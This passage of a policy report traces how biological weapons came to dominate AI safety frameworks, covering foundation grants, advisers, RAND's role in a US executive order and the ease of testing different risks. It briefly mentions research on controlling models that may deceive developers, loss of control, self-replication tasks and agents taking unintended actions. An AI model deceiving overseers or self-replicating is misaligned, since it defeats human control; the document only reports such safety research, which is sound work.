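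The differences between the texts also suggest that governments did more than copy. Ministers in Seoul left out cyberattacks, the Europeans kept manipulation, California added crimes by unsupervised models, and the Trump administration wrote an order about cyber alone. Each variation has a plausible local reason, such as Europe's long concern with fundamental rights or Washington's alarm about Mythos.

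The inclusion of biological weapons is harder to explain by fresh judgment alone. None of these texts comes with a published ranking of biological misuse against other dangers on the same scale, so there is no direct evidence that each government reached its own conclusion. Their judgments also shared sources, since the same companies briefed several governments and tested with the same contractors. Without such a ranking, agreement between Washington, London and Brussels should be treated as weaker evidence than three independent judgments.

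China would be a better check, because its officials had less contact with American companies and no wish to follow American policy. The official English version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, warns that AI will make it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Biden's order had defined a dangerous model as one that made it easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons. Chinese officials may well have weighed the threat for themselves, but they seem to have taken their wording from the order.

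## Grants, advisers and lobbying

Several of the organisations that advised Washington on AI in 2023 had Open Philanthropy as their main donor or had just received large gifts from it. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a foundation that mostly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, publishes many of the same grants. Open Philanthropy had programmes on both advanced AI and pandemics before anyone tested a chatbot's knowledge of weapons, so it is the obvious place to look for evidence that biological weapons got onto AI safety agendas because of funding.

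### Sums and purposes

The two foundations publish pages for their grants. These are the main grants to groups that worked on AI policy or wrote biology tests for AI models.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launching a think tank on security and new technology, starting with AI |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
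| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
| January 2022 | Policy fellowships | $2.9 million | Placing fellows in AI or biosecurity policy |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and research on emerging technology |
| May 2023 | RAND | $16.5 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Policy training, a graduate school, China studies, emerging technology |
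| November 2024 | SecureBio | $4 million | General support |

The first grant has the fullest explanation, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The foundation wrote that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and "emergent effects", such as arms races. It did not mention biological weapons. It also worried that regulating AI "could be premature", and said one risk of the grant was that CSET might draw regulators' attention too early.

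Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* and *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* together list almost $47 million in grants for 2021. An article on CSET's site and later press reports give $42 million. By either count, CSET received around $100 million in three years.

RAND, a much older and larger think tank, received $32.5 million in 2023, in gifts made in April, May and October. Its president, Jason Matheny, who had earlier founded CSET, could spend all of it as he chose. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, he put the April money into a training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes a similar use for the October money, plus a new centre for China studies. Only the May gift was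 for biology, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Biosecurity Policy* does not mention AI among the gift's purposes. That gift seems to have grown over time, as Politico reported $10 million in October 2023 and an earlier version of Open Philanthropy's page gave $14 million.

Later gifts to RAND were smaller than those of May and October 2023. They included $6 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy, and $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

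SecureBio, whose questions Anthropic and xAI have used, received $1.4 million over three years from Open Philanthropy for research on risks from advanced biotechnology. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* lists another $4 million in 2024. The clearest example of a grant for testing AI is only $37,000, listed in Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. It was given in March 2025 to find out how well a group of experts working together would do on SecureBio's virology test. General support can also pay for tests, so the total for AI testing is probably higher, but the grant pages do not include it.

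Much of the biosecurity programme has nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy's grants include $1 million for a flu drug, $755,000 for a South African study of far-ultraviolet light, which can disinfect air, and $3.4 million for a SecureBio project that monitors for new pathogens. Adding the whole biosecurity budget to the AI budget would therefore greatly overstate what the foundation spent on the chatbot scenario.

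### Why one funder might favour the overlap

A project on AI and biological weapons suits this funder better than most because either programme can pay for it and the foundation already employs people who can judge both halves. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowships for people interested in new technologies, "especially AI and biotechnology", and filed the resulting grant under both programmes. Young biologists and machine learning specialists could go through the same training, meet the same officials and look for work in the same offices, and some were likely to end up working on problems that combined the two fields.

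In a spring 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving itself connected AI with biological risk. It wrote that AI could lower barriers for people seeking new biological weapons, and that advanced AI systems might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways. The second is a loss-of-control scenario involving biology, so it concerns both the foundation's AI and biosecurity programmes.

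A donor with programmes on AI and workers' rights would presumably have trained different fellows, who might have found unfair dismissal by algorithm just as natural a subject. But Open Philanthropy chose AI and pandemics because it thought they could cause global catastrophes. If it was right about both, the overlap between them deserved funding on its merits, and the grants were only the means by which the severity of the risk influenced policy.

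### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon, a non-profit, in 2022. Three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

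Critics told Politico that this amounted to a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the emphasis on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on, so whoever set the subject then would crowd out everyone else.

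Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, direct fellows to particular offices or screen them for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had taken no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe.

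Summarising Politico's findings in Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong for the first fellowships, since Open Philanthropy published the names of all fifteen 2022 fellows and where they worked. Ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. One of the ten joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that campaigns on privacy and discrimination. The criticism fits Horizon's later funding better, since Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's budget came from Open Philanthropy.

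Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a digest of tax filings, lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable for 2024. Both pass on money from donors they do not have to name, so outsiders cannot tell who gave it.

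None of this shows what the fellows achieved. Senator Todd Young's office told Politico that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and found that the fellows' published profiles mentioned controls on chip exports to China. One fellow had studied whether such controls could reduce "converged AI and bio risks", a combination one would expect given the fellowship's design. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

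### RAND and the executive order

RAND's influence is better documented than the fellows'. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made this request because the plan was not final. In September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, particularly biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said that such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

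In December 2023 Politico published a second investigation, into Biden's executive order. The fullest summary is in a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to the letter, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the duty to report safety tests. RAND's spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes his defence that RAND exists to analyse important topics and share the results. The Washington Examiner reports that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analysis had informed "a key executive action" due the following week.

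Cruz wrote that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. That would be consistent with RAND having drafted those provisions, but also with RAND and the White House having discussed the same ideas for months. Much of the order's reporting rule follows the July commitments and OpenAI's system card, so RAND's involvement can explain only part of the order. RAND is a more plausible source for what was new in October, such as the lower computing threshold for models trained on biological sequences, but the public record does not show who wrote that passage.

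RAND denied that its donors affected its findings. Its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, cited strict rules against influence by funders and said that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. In his letter, Cruz accused RAND of promoting censorship, citing its government contracts on disinformation and a 2024 paper that proposed rules for moderating AI-generated content. This work supports Hiday's second point, because misinformation is one of the topics that the critics in Politico feared RAND's funder would push off the agenda.

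People from CSET also worked in the White House. Matheny held senior posts there from March 2021 to June 2022 and recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. He is best known for restricting chip exports to China, which does little to explain the growing focus on biological weapons in AI safety agendas.

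### One claim and its footnotes

A donor can also influence policy through the research that advisers cite. In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) followed up every reference about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 GovAI paper. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly for anyone to download and modify. 1a3orn wrote that, to support this conclusion, research must show both that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that the lack of this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon.

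The paper claims that certain models could "materially assist development of biological and chemical weapons" and cites two sources. The first is the MIT classroom exercise of June 2023, in which students without graduate training in science questioned chatbots about pandemics. No comparison group used a search engine, so the exercise could not measure what the chatbots added, which the claim depends on. The second is an overview of how language models and biological design tools might contribute to misuse. It reports no experiment of its own and calls it "an open question" whether language models teach such subjects better than search engines do. The overview cites the classroom exercise as evidence, so both references rest on the same experiment.

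The same exercise appears in a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and in a statement that the think tank Helena issued after a meeting on biosecurity. 1a3orn found that Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone involved: SecureBio, where two of the exercise's authors worked, the overview's author, Helena, the Center for AI Safety and GovAI. 1a3orn suggested that the foundation either had sincerely wanted to know the answer and paid for studies that could not provide it, or had wanted respectable sources to cite for a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie in between.

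Several people who worked in the field replied to the post. Some pointed out that the GovAI paper was about future models and said in a footnote that it did not claim existing ones were too risky. The footnote also disclaims any prediction about the next generation. But as 1a3orn answered, the paper elsewhere calls it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks, and it recommends steps for governments to take soon. One can prepare for something without predicting it, but a hurried official would probably have concluded that the evidence was stronger than it was.

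A second SecureBio study, which tested an open model, also had no comparison group using a search engine. One of its authors conceded that such a group would have made the work much more rigorous. The author agreed that the study did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk, but stood by its warning about later ones. The author argued that language models act as cheap experts as well as sources of facts, and that anyone who expects them to speed up drug research should expect them to help with weapons too.

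Another SecureBio employee said that people in biosecurity often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. This helps explain why sincere researchers might cite weak public studies for a belief they formed on other grounds. But secret evidence gives outsiders little reason to share the belief, and the employee admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret evidence should invite critics to examine it and pay them for their time.

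There is some evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy was paying for alarming findings. Commenters noted that it had also funded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had argued that developing a usable weapon is a far bigger obstacle than the basic knowledge. One commenter, after eighteen months at an organisation the foundation supported, could recall only one project that it had asked for. The stronger evidence comes from RAND, which had received a $16.5 million biosecurity gift from the foundation before it published its study of attack plans in January 2024. The study found no significant benefit from language models.

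1a3orn was right about the footnotes, and the charge that the foundation told researchers what to conclude looks weak. But donors can leave researchers entirely free and still make the published literature lean one way by choosing whom to support, because people who already worry about a danger get salaries while those who doubt it find other work.

### Company interests and opposing lobbies

OpenAI and Anthropic had a commercial interest in these rules. They sell access to models that they keep on their own servers, so a ban on openly releasing powerful models would have affected them little and hurt rivals such as Meta, which gave its models away. Raji told Politico that licensing would also favour incumbents, because few firms could afford to comply. Moskovitz had links to both companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Holden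 Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei.

Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden the companies with the most resources and leave smaller developers alone. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to a charity. The companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for it, but Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A commercial motive may well have made some executives more willing to talk about biology, but it would not have given them a reason to choose biology over cyberattacks, since an open model can help hackers too.

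One person who replied to 1a3orn thought it quite possible that open models stronger than GPT-4 would be banned within two years over biological risk. No such ban followed, and developers have since released open models much stronger than GPT-4. Opponents of restrictions had organised quickly. In the week of the executive order and the Bletchley summit, Mozilla published a statement, signed by dozens of researchers and executives, that defended openness as a route to safety. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others wrote to Biden objecting to the order's treatment of open models.

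California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, sponsored the bill and helped define the dangers it covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after opposition from Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and OpenAI.

Campaign money then grew on both sides. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. Altman had given $1 million to Trump's second inaugural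 fund, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. The group also notes that Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws in December 2025, shortly after OpenAI had argued that federal rules should override them. These campaigns are mainly about who may regulate AI and how strictly, and neither side is spending money to shift the safety agenda from biological weapons to fraud or discrimination.

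Most of the money for the tests themselves came from elsewhere. Anthropic paid for Gryphon's work in 2023, and Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million, several times Open Philanthropy's biosecurity gift to RAND. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025, some of it to groups that assess whether AI could speed up biological misuse. Grantees then took their results to officials. SecureBio reports that in 2025 it briefed staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented to a committee that advises on export controls.

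### Testing the explanation by dates

Open Philanthropy was funding both AI and biosecurity work by 2018, when one of its staff helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had no biological scenario. Over the next three years the foundation gave CSET around $100 million, but biological weapons still did not become the leading worry about language models, which shows that money alone was not enough.

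The first tests and Matheny's Senate testimony in March 2023 also came before that year's gifts to RAND, so the idea cannot have come from those gifts. The gifts, made in April and May, did arrive in time to affect the October order, and RAND's part in drafting it is the strongest evidence for the funding explanation. Earlier grants had paid for people, so when ministers and senators suddenly wanted advice on AI in 2023, CSET, RAND and the fellowships could offer staff who knew the subject and already took catastrophic risks seriously.

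Grant records would not show influence between friends. Dario Amodei once shared a home with Karnofsky, and several founders of Anthropic moved in the same circles as the foundation's staff. They could have persuaded one another about pandemics without any money changing hands, in which case the grants and the company's priorities would both result from beliefs the group already shared.

The foundation's priorities are even harder to reconcile with the list. It worried most about loss of control, which most of the company policies in METR's comparison leave out. The policies cover cyberattacks far more often, but the Hewlett Foundation was an important early funder of that subject at CSET. Its page *Georgetown University* records $2 million for the CyberAI programme in 2019, and a second Hewlett page records another $3 million in 2022.

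The foundation had a separate pandemic programme, which gave it an ordinary reason to fund biology. If it worried mainly about loss of control, it might have promoted biological risk because senators already understood it, hoping that the same tests and institutions would later be used for loss of control. The grant pages contain no such plan, though Amodei made a similar argument openly in 2023, when he told the Senate that nearer risks could "serve as practice".

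The funding figures up to 2026 point the same way. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation gives these totals:

| Year | AI safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for more than $1 billion | More than $150 million so far |

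In each full year, the AI programme spent more than five times as much as the biosecurity programme. The foundation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be deceiving their developers, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving no longer distributes only one couple's money; in 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors.

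Most of this spending came after the list was in company policies and government remits, so it cannot explain how the list began. If grants change agendas after a delay, loss of control should get more weight relative to biological weapons over the next few years. Meta and OpenAI have already added loss of control, but OpenAI did so in a document written partly to show that it follows the European code.

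## Why some scenarios are easier to test and agree on

Open Philanthropy worried most about loss of control, yet far more companies covered biological weapons in their policies than covered it. This could be because biological threats are easier to test and agree on. Several organisations have publicly given reasons for their choice of threats, but those reasons only partly fit this explanation.

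Anthropic came closest to giving the legibility explanation in its July 2023 post about its biology tests. It said that governments are "naturally familiar with" national security, so companies and governments could work together on it. It added that security agencies already had many experts who could help write threat scenarios and tests. Anthropic told the British government that a former British official led the work. But the remark about familiarity comes from a passage on future plans, so it better explains why Anthropic took its results to governments than why it started with biology.

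In September 2025 Anthropic gave two other reasons, neither related to ease of testing. One was the severity of an attack with a virus. The other was that the material obstacles to making one may have fallen, because DNA synthesis is cheaper, suppliers sell standard reagent kits, and basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy. A company defending an old decision can pick its best argument, so this is weaker evidence about its reasons in 2023 than a document from that year would be. Still, Amodei also stressed severity in his 2023 Senate testimony.

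### What other developers and testers said

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines a tracked danger as "measurable" if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its criteria. In its announcement, OpenAI described the tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations".

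The same revision removed nuclear weapons and persuasion from the tracked list, for nearly opposite reasons. Nuclear weapons are clearly severe enough to track, but OpenAI cited the difficulty of getting the material. It also said that the necessary expertise is classified, so a company cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Although governments are very familiar with nuclear weapons, the secrecy around them made the company's tests harder.

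OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It did not cite difficulty of measurement. Under other policies, OpenAI continued to ban political manipulation and investigate influence operations. The legibility explanation therefore fits the nuclear decision fairly well, but the persuasion decision depends on how a company defines severity. A definition based on deaths and dollars largely excludes damage to an election.

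European rules later led OpenAI to bring manipulation back into its documents, though in a weaker form. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyberattacks and loss of control, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and defines no levels for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before release. This is plausible because a campaign's success depends on its accounts, platform and audience as well as the model.

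*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, also narrows its subject. It concentrates on the first two of four sources of harm: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that arise from the interaction of many people and systems. Even for those two, it warns that turning an abstract capability threshold into a set of tests takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling". Designing tests for a danger with no clear path from model to harm would take even more.

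The British institute was the most open about how staffing affected its choice of risks. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published when the institute had about two dozen researchers, explained that it had begun with significant and plausible risks for which it had its own experts or could find partners, and acknowledged that this left out other risks. A later document, AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, adds that the institute considers whether a government-backed body is best placed to find a solution. That comes close to making legibility an official criterion, though the same list includes severity and threats to national security.

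Two of the institute's early experiments show that a clear numerical result is not enough to keep a subject on the agenda. In one, researchers asked language models released between 2021 and 2023 101 microbiology questions, and the share of correct answers rose from about 5% to 60%. In the other, they asked a model for career advice for invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian. The second test was about as easy to run and score as the first, but a year later the government removed bias from the institute's priorities and kept biology.

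### What evaluators find hard

In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), METR's co-founder describes how the organization designs its tests. It starts with a story of how something very bad might happen and works out what a model would have to do at each stage. It then turns those activities into tasks that a computer can run and score, and looks for shorter, cheaper tasks that predict the same result. Each step loses some realism. For example, if the story has a model paying criminals to use their servers, testers need a harmless imitation.

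According to Barnes, tests are harder to build when they need scarce expertise, laboratory work or human subjects. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and testers cannot simply reset and rerun them. Human baselines can also mislead. An Anthropic engineer scored zero on one of METR's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed. Barnes also warned that models tend to pass quickly built tests long before they can do the real work.

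By this account, biological weapons and manipulation are both hard to test. Testing for biological weapons seems easy because testers mostly use questions and written plans instead of laboratory work. They can similarly test for manipulation by measuring how far a conversation changes someone's opinion, as the British institute did in its large persuasion experiment. So difficulty of testing cannot be the main reason company policies cover biological weapons so much more often than manipulation.

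METR's work is further evidence that researchers can choose a danger to study before they have a good test for it. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. For years it did this indirectly, by measuring what agents could do on a computer. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that nobody intended.

How easily people can agree on a scenario may matter more than how easily they can test it. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, described what METR's policy team had learned from advising companies on their frameworks. People disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, and they rarely settle the argument. A specific scenario lets them set it aside and agree on what to do if a model reaches a given level of capability. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away has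 little reason to object, because the commitment requires almost nothing unless a model reaches that level.

Painter also said that companies ask whether a test measures uplift, and which tests and partners they can use. In biology, tests and partners were available early because SecureBio and others sold or shared their work. Companies seldom ask why they should test for automated AI research. Painter thinks they find the reason intuitive: if AI systems can improve themselves, a company can no longer be confident about what its models cannot do, in biology or anything else. People with different main worries can therefore all support testing for it.

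### Research on the AI safety community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, outside researchers Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the community from which many of these testers came. They examined how the field maintains itself by analysing four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research reinforce each other, and its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

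Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the team began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and they treated it like any other grant without looking into the ideas behind it. Ahmed met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who liked the community but did not agree with all of its ideas. The team had wondered whether the field would dissolve within a year, but it grew even though Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt.

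The study helps explain how a small field gained influence, but it is less useful on how biological weapons reached the top of the list. It does not examine the company teams and government offices that chose the tests, and the community it describes formed around the fear of uncontrolled AI. It also leaves out rival groups such as AI ethics researchers, so readers cannot tell whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. It appeared in a journal issue about the consolidation of power, whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news site Transformer, takes a similar but milder view of the field's separateness, suggesting that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

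In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described how the ideas spread. She said that donors pay for fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of influential figures in AI come from AI safety. This supports the advocacy explanation in general, but we can't tell from it which dangers those people talked about.

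Two other studies looked at what members of the community think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked how to prevent an existential catastrophe, so the answers cannot show how the specialists would rank that risk against fraud or discrimination. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used software to classify the community's online posts and found a clear shift towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and a smaller one after GPT-4. Most people who posted wrote about the whole range of risks, so the shift did not come from the community splitting into groups with separate concerns. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, months before the White House had a list, which suggests that the community was not simply following official categories.

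*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, analyses a sample of technical safety experiments, along with collaboration networks and job advertisements. It argues that researchers made the speculative risk of rogue AI tangible by building small artificial worlds, stress-testing models, looking for telltale behaviour and proving that a behaviour could occur at all. The British institute did the same for self-replication by breaking it down into 50 tasks. Loss of control had few tests in 2023 and many by 2026. Scenarios that are easy to test attract attention and money, which in turn help make them easier to test.

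### Safety as a security matter

Describing AI dangers as threats to national security has practical advantages. Governments know things about hostile groups' plans that companies do not, as Anthropic pointed out in 2025, and they can keep dangerous test results secret. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence laboratory. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that about 100 people work at the institute, some from the intelligence agencies, and describes it as a blueprint for other governments. An institute with such staff and partners can study a weapons scenario much more easily than unfair hiring.

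Some critics object to how appeals to national security affect regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what large companies wrote when the US government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Google and Amazon all appealed to national security, which Amazon argued was "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that when officials treat leadership in AI as a matter of national survival, they stop weighing the options on policy questions that have several reasonable answers. But governments have also used national security to justify demanding more testing, as Biden did in 2023, so the argument does not always favour the companies.

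Safety engineers have a different complaint, because they traditionally assess a particular system in a particular setting, such as the controls of a power station, and have no standard way to certify something as safe in general. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies are replacing such assessments with broad capability evaluations, even for military uses such as surveillance and finding targets. A model that is no use to a bioterrorist may still misidentify a school as a barracks. If generals accept the results of a biology evaluation as evidence that a model is safe for military use, the security approach could make the armed forces less safe.

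In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) criticize how the field uses the word "safety". They point out that people in the field often talk as if AI safety covered only catastrophes from future systems, or as if it were a branch of safety engineering. They prefer the simple view that any research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on discrimination.

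Security also makes it easier for rivals to agree, up to a point. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors could gain from sharing it. Its list of capabilities includes psychological manipulation alongside weapons and hacking. But it cautions that methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share.

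### Three dangers compared

These accounts suggest seven features that make a scenario easy to test and agree on. Testers need a bad outcome they can define, a human performance to compare with the model's, and experts who can grade the results. It also helps if an agency already deals with the danger, if the harm could be traced to one model, if rival parties and countries agree it is a danger, and if precautions cost the developer few sales.

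The focus on harms traceable to a single model comes from the definitions in the frameworks. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, noted that Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". This definition leaves out attacks that combine several models, each harmless alone, and slower routes to catastrophe, such as an arms race or misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating these longer chains of causes but doubted that anyone could predict them reliably.

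The table rates biological uplift, mass manipulation and concentration of power on the seven features. Concentration of power here means a small group using AI to gain unchecked control over a government or economy. The ratings are this report's own analysis.

| Feature | Biological uplift | Mass manipulation | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable bad outcome | Strong: a working weapon, with deaths to count | Partial: testers can measure a change of opinion, but people dispute when persuasion becomes harm | Weak: a coup is clear, a gradual loss of checks is not |
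| Human baseline | Strong: specialists, or novices with the internet | Strong: human persuaders | Weak: no single task to compare |
| Expert graders | Strong for written plans, though experts disagree about the overall risk | Hardly needed: participants report their own views | Weak: historians and lawyers could judge scenarios, but have no agreed scale |
| Agency in charge | Strong: health, defence and arms control bodies | Partial: election, media and intelligence bodies each have a share | Weak: courts and competition authorities cover parts, and the government may be the culprit |
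| Traceable to one model | Partial: one model could advise one attacker, but several could contribute | Weak: platforms, accounts and campaigners all contribute | Weak: the cause may be many systems and years of decisions |
| Agreement across parties | Strong: treaties and support from both main American parties | Weak: each side suspects the other of censorship or propaganda | Weak: most people oppose tyranny but disagree about who threatens it |
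| Little conflict with sales | Mostly strong: blocked questions annoy some biologists | Weak: advertising and sales depend on persuasion | Weak: customers buy AI to gain an advantage, and developers gain power themselves |

Manipulation does about as well as biology on the experimental features but worse on the institutional ones, which are who is in charge, who agrees, and who loses money. Scott's idea of legibility explains this better than measurability alone, because his forestry officials also left out things they could have counted. For manipulation, agreement on where persuasion becomes harm would help more than a better test.

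Concentration of power is hard to test and agree on by almost every measure. The governments and AI companies that would run the tests are also the most likely to gain too much power, a problem with no parallel in testing for biological threats. An outside group could study the danger, but it would need access that only those governments and companies can grant.

These features do not explain everything on the list. No agency is in charge of automated AI research, and companies want it because it would speed up their work. Yet half of the policies in METR's comparison set a threshold for it. It does have a human baseline. METR gave experienced researchers eight hours for difficult research tasks, and Painter reported in early 2025 that the models of the time did about as well as the humans had in their first two hours. But other subjects also have human baselines, and the policies don't cover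 them. A better explanation is the belief that self-improving AI would make every other danger harder to control, which is a judgment about severity.

### Starting with what testers can measure

Developers can reasonably reply that they had to start somewhere. A test that falsely reassures people can be worse than no test, and an institute with two dozen researchers cannot study everything. In 2023, Anthropic expected that methods from its biology project would later help with dangers such as deception. Painter has seen frameworks lead companies to hire more safety and security staff, because managers realise that missing safeguards could delay a product. The British institute promised to expand its work as it gained staff, and its later agenda includes criminal misuse, human influence and the resilience of society.

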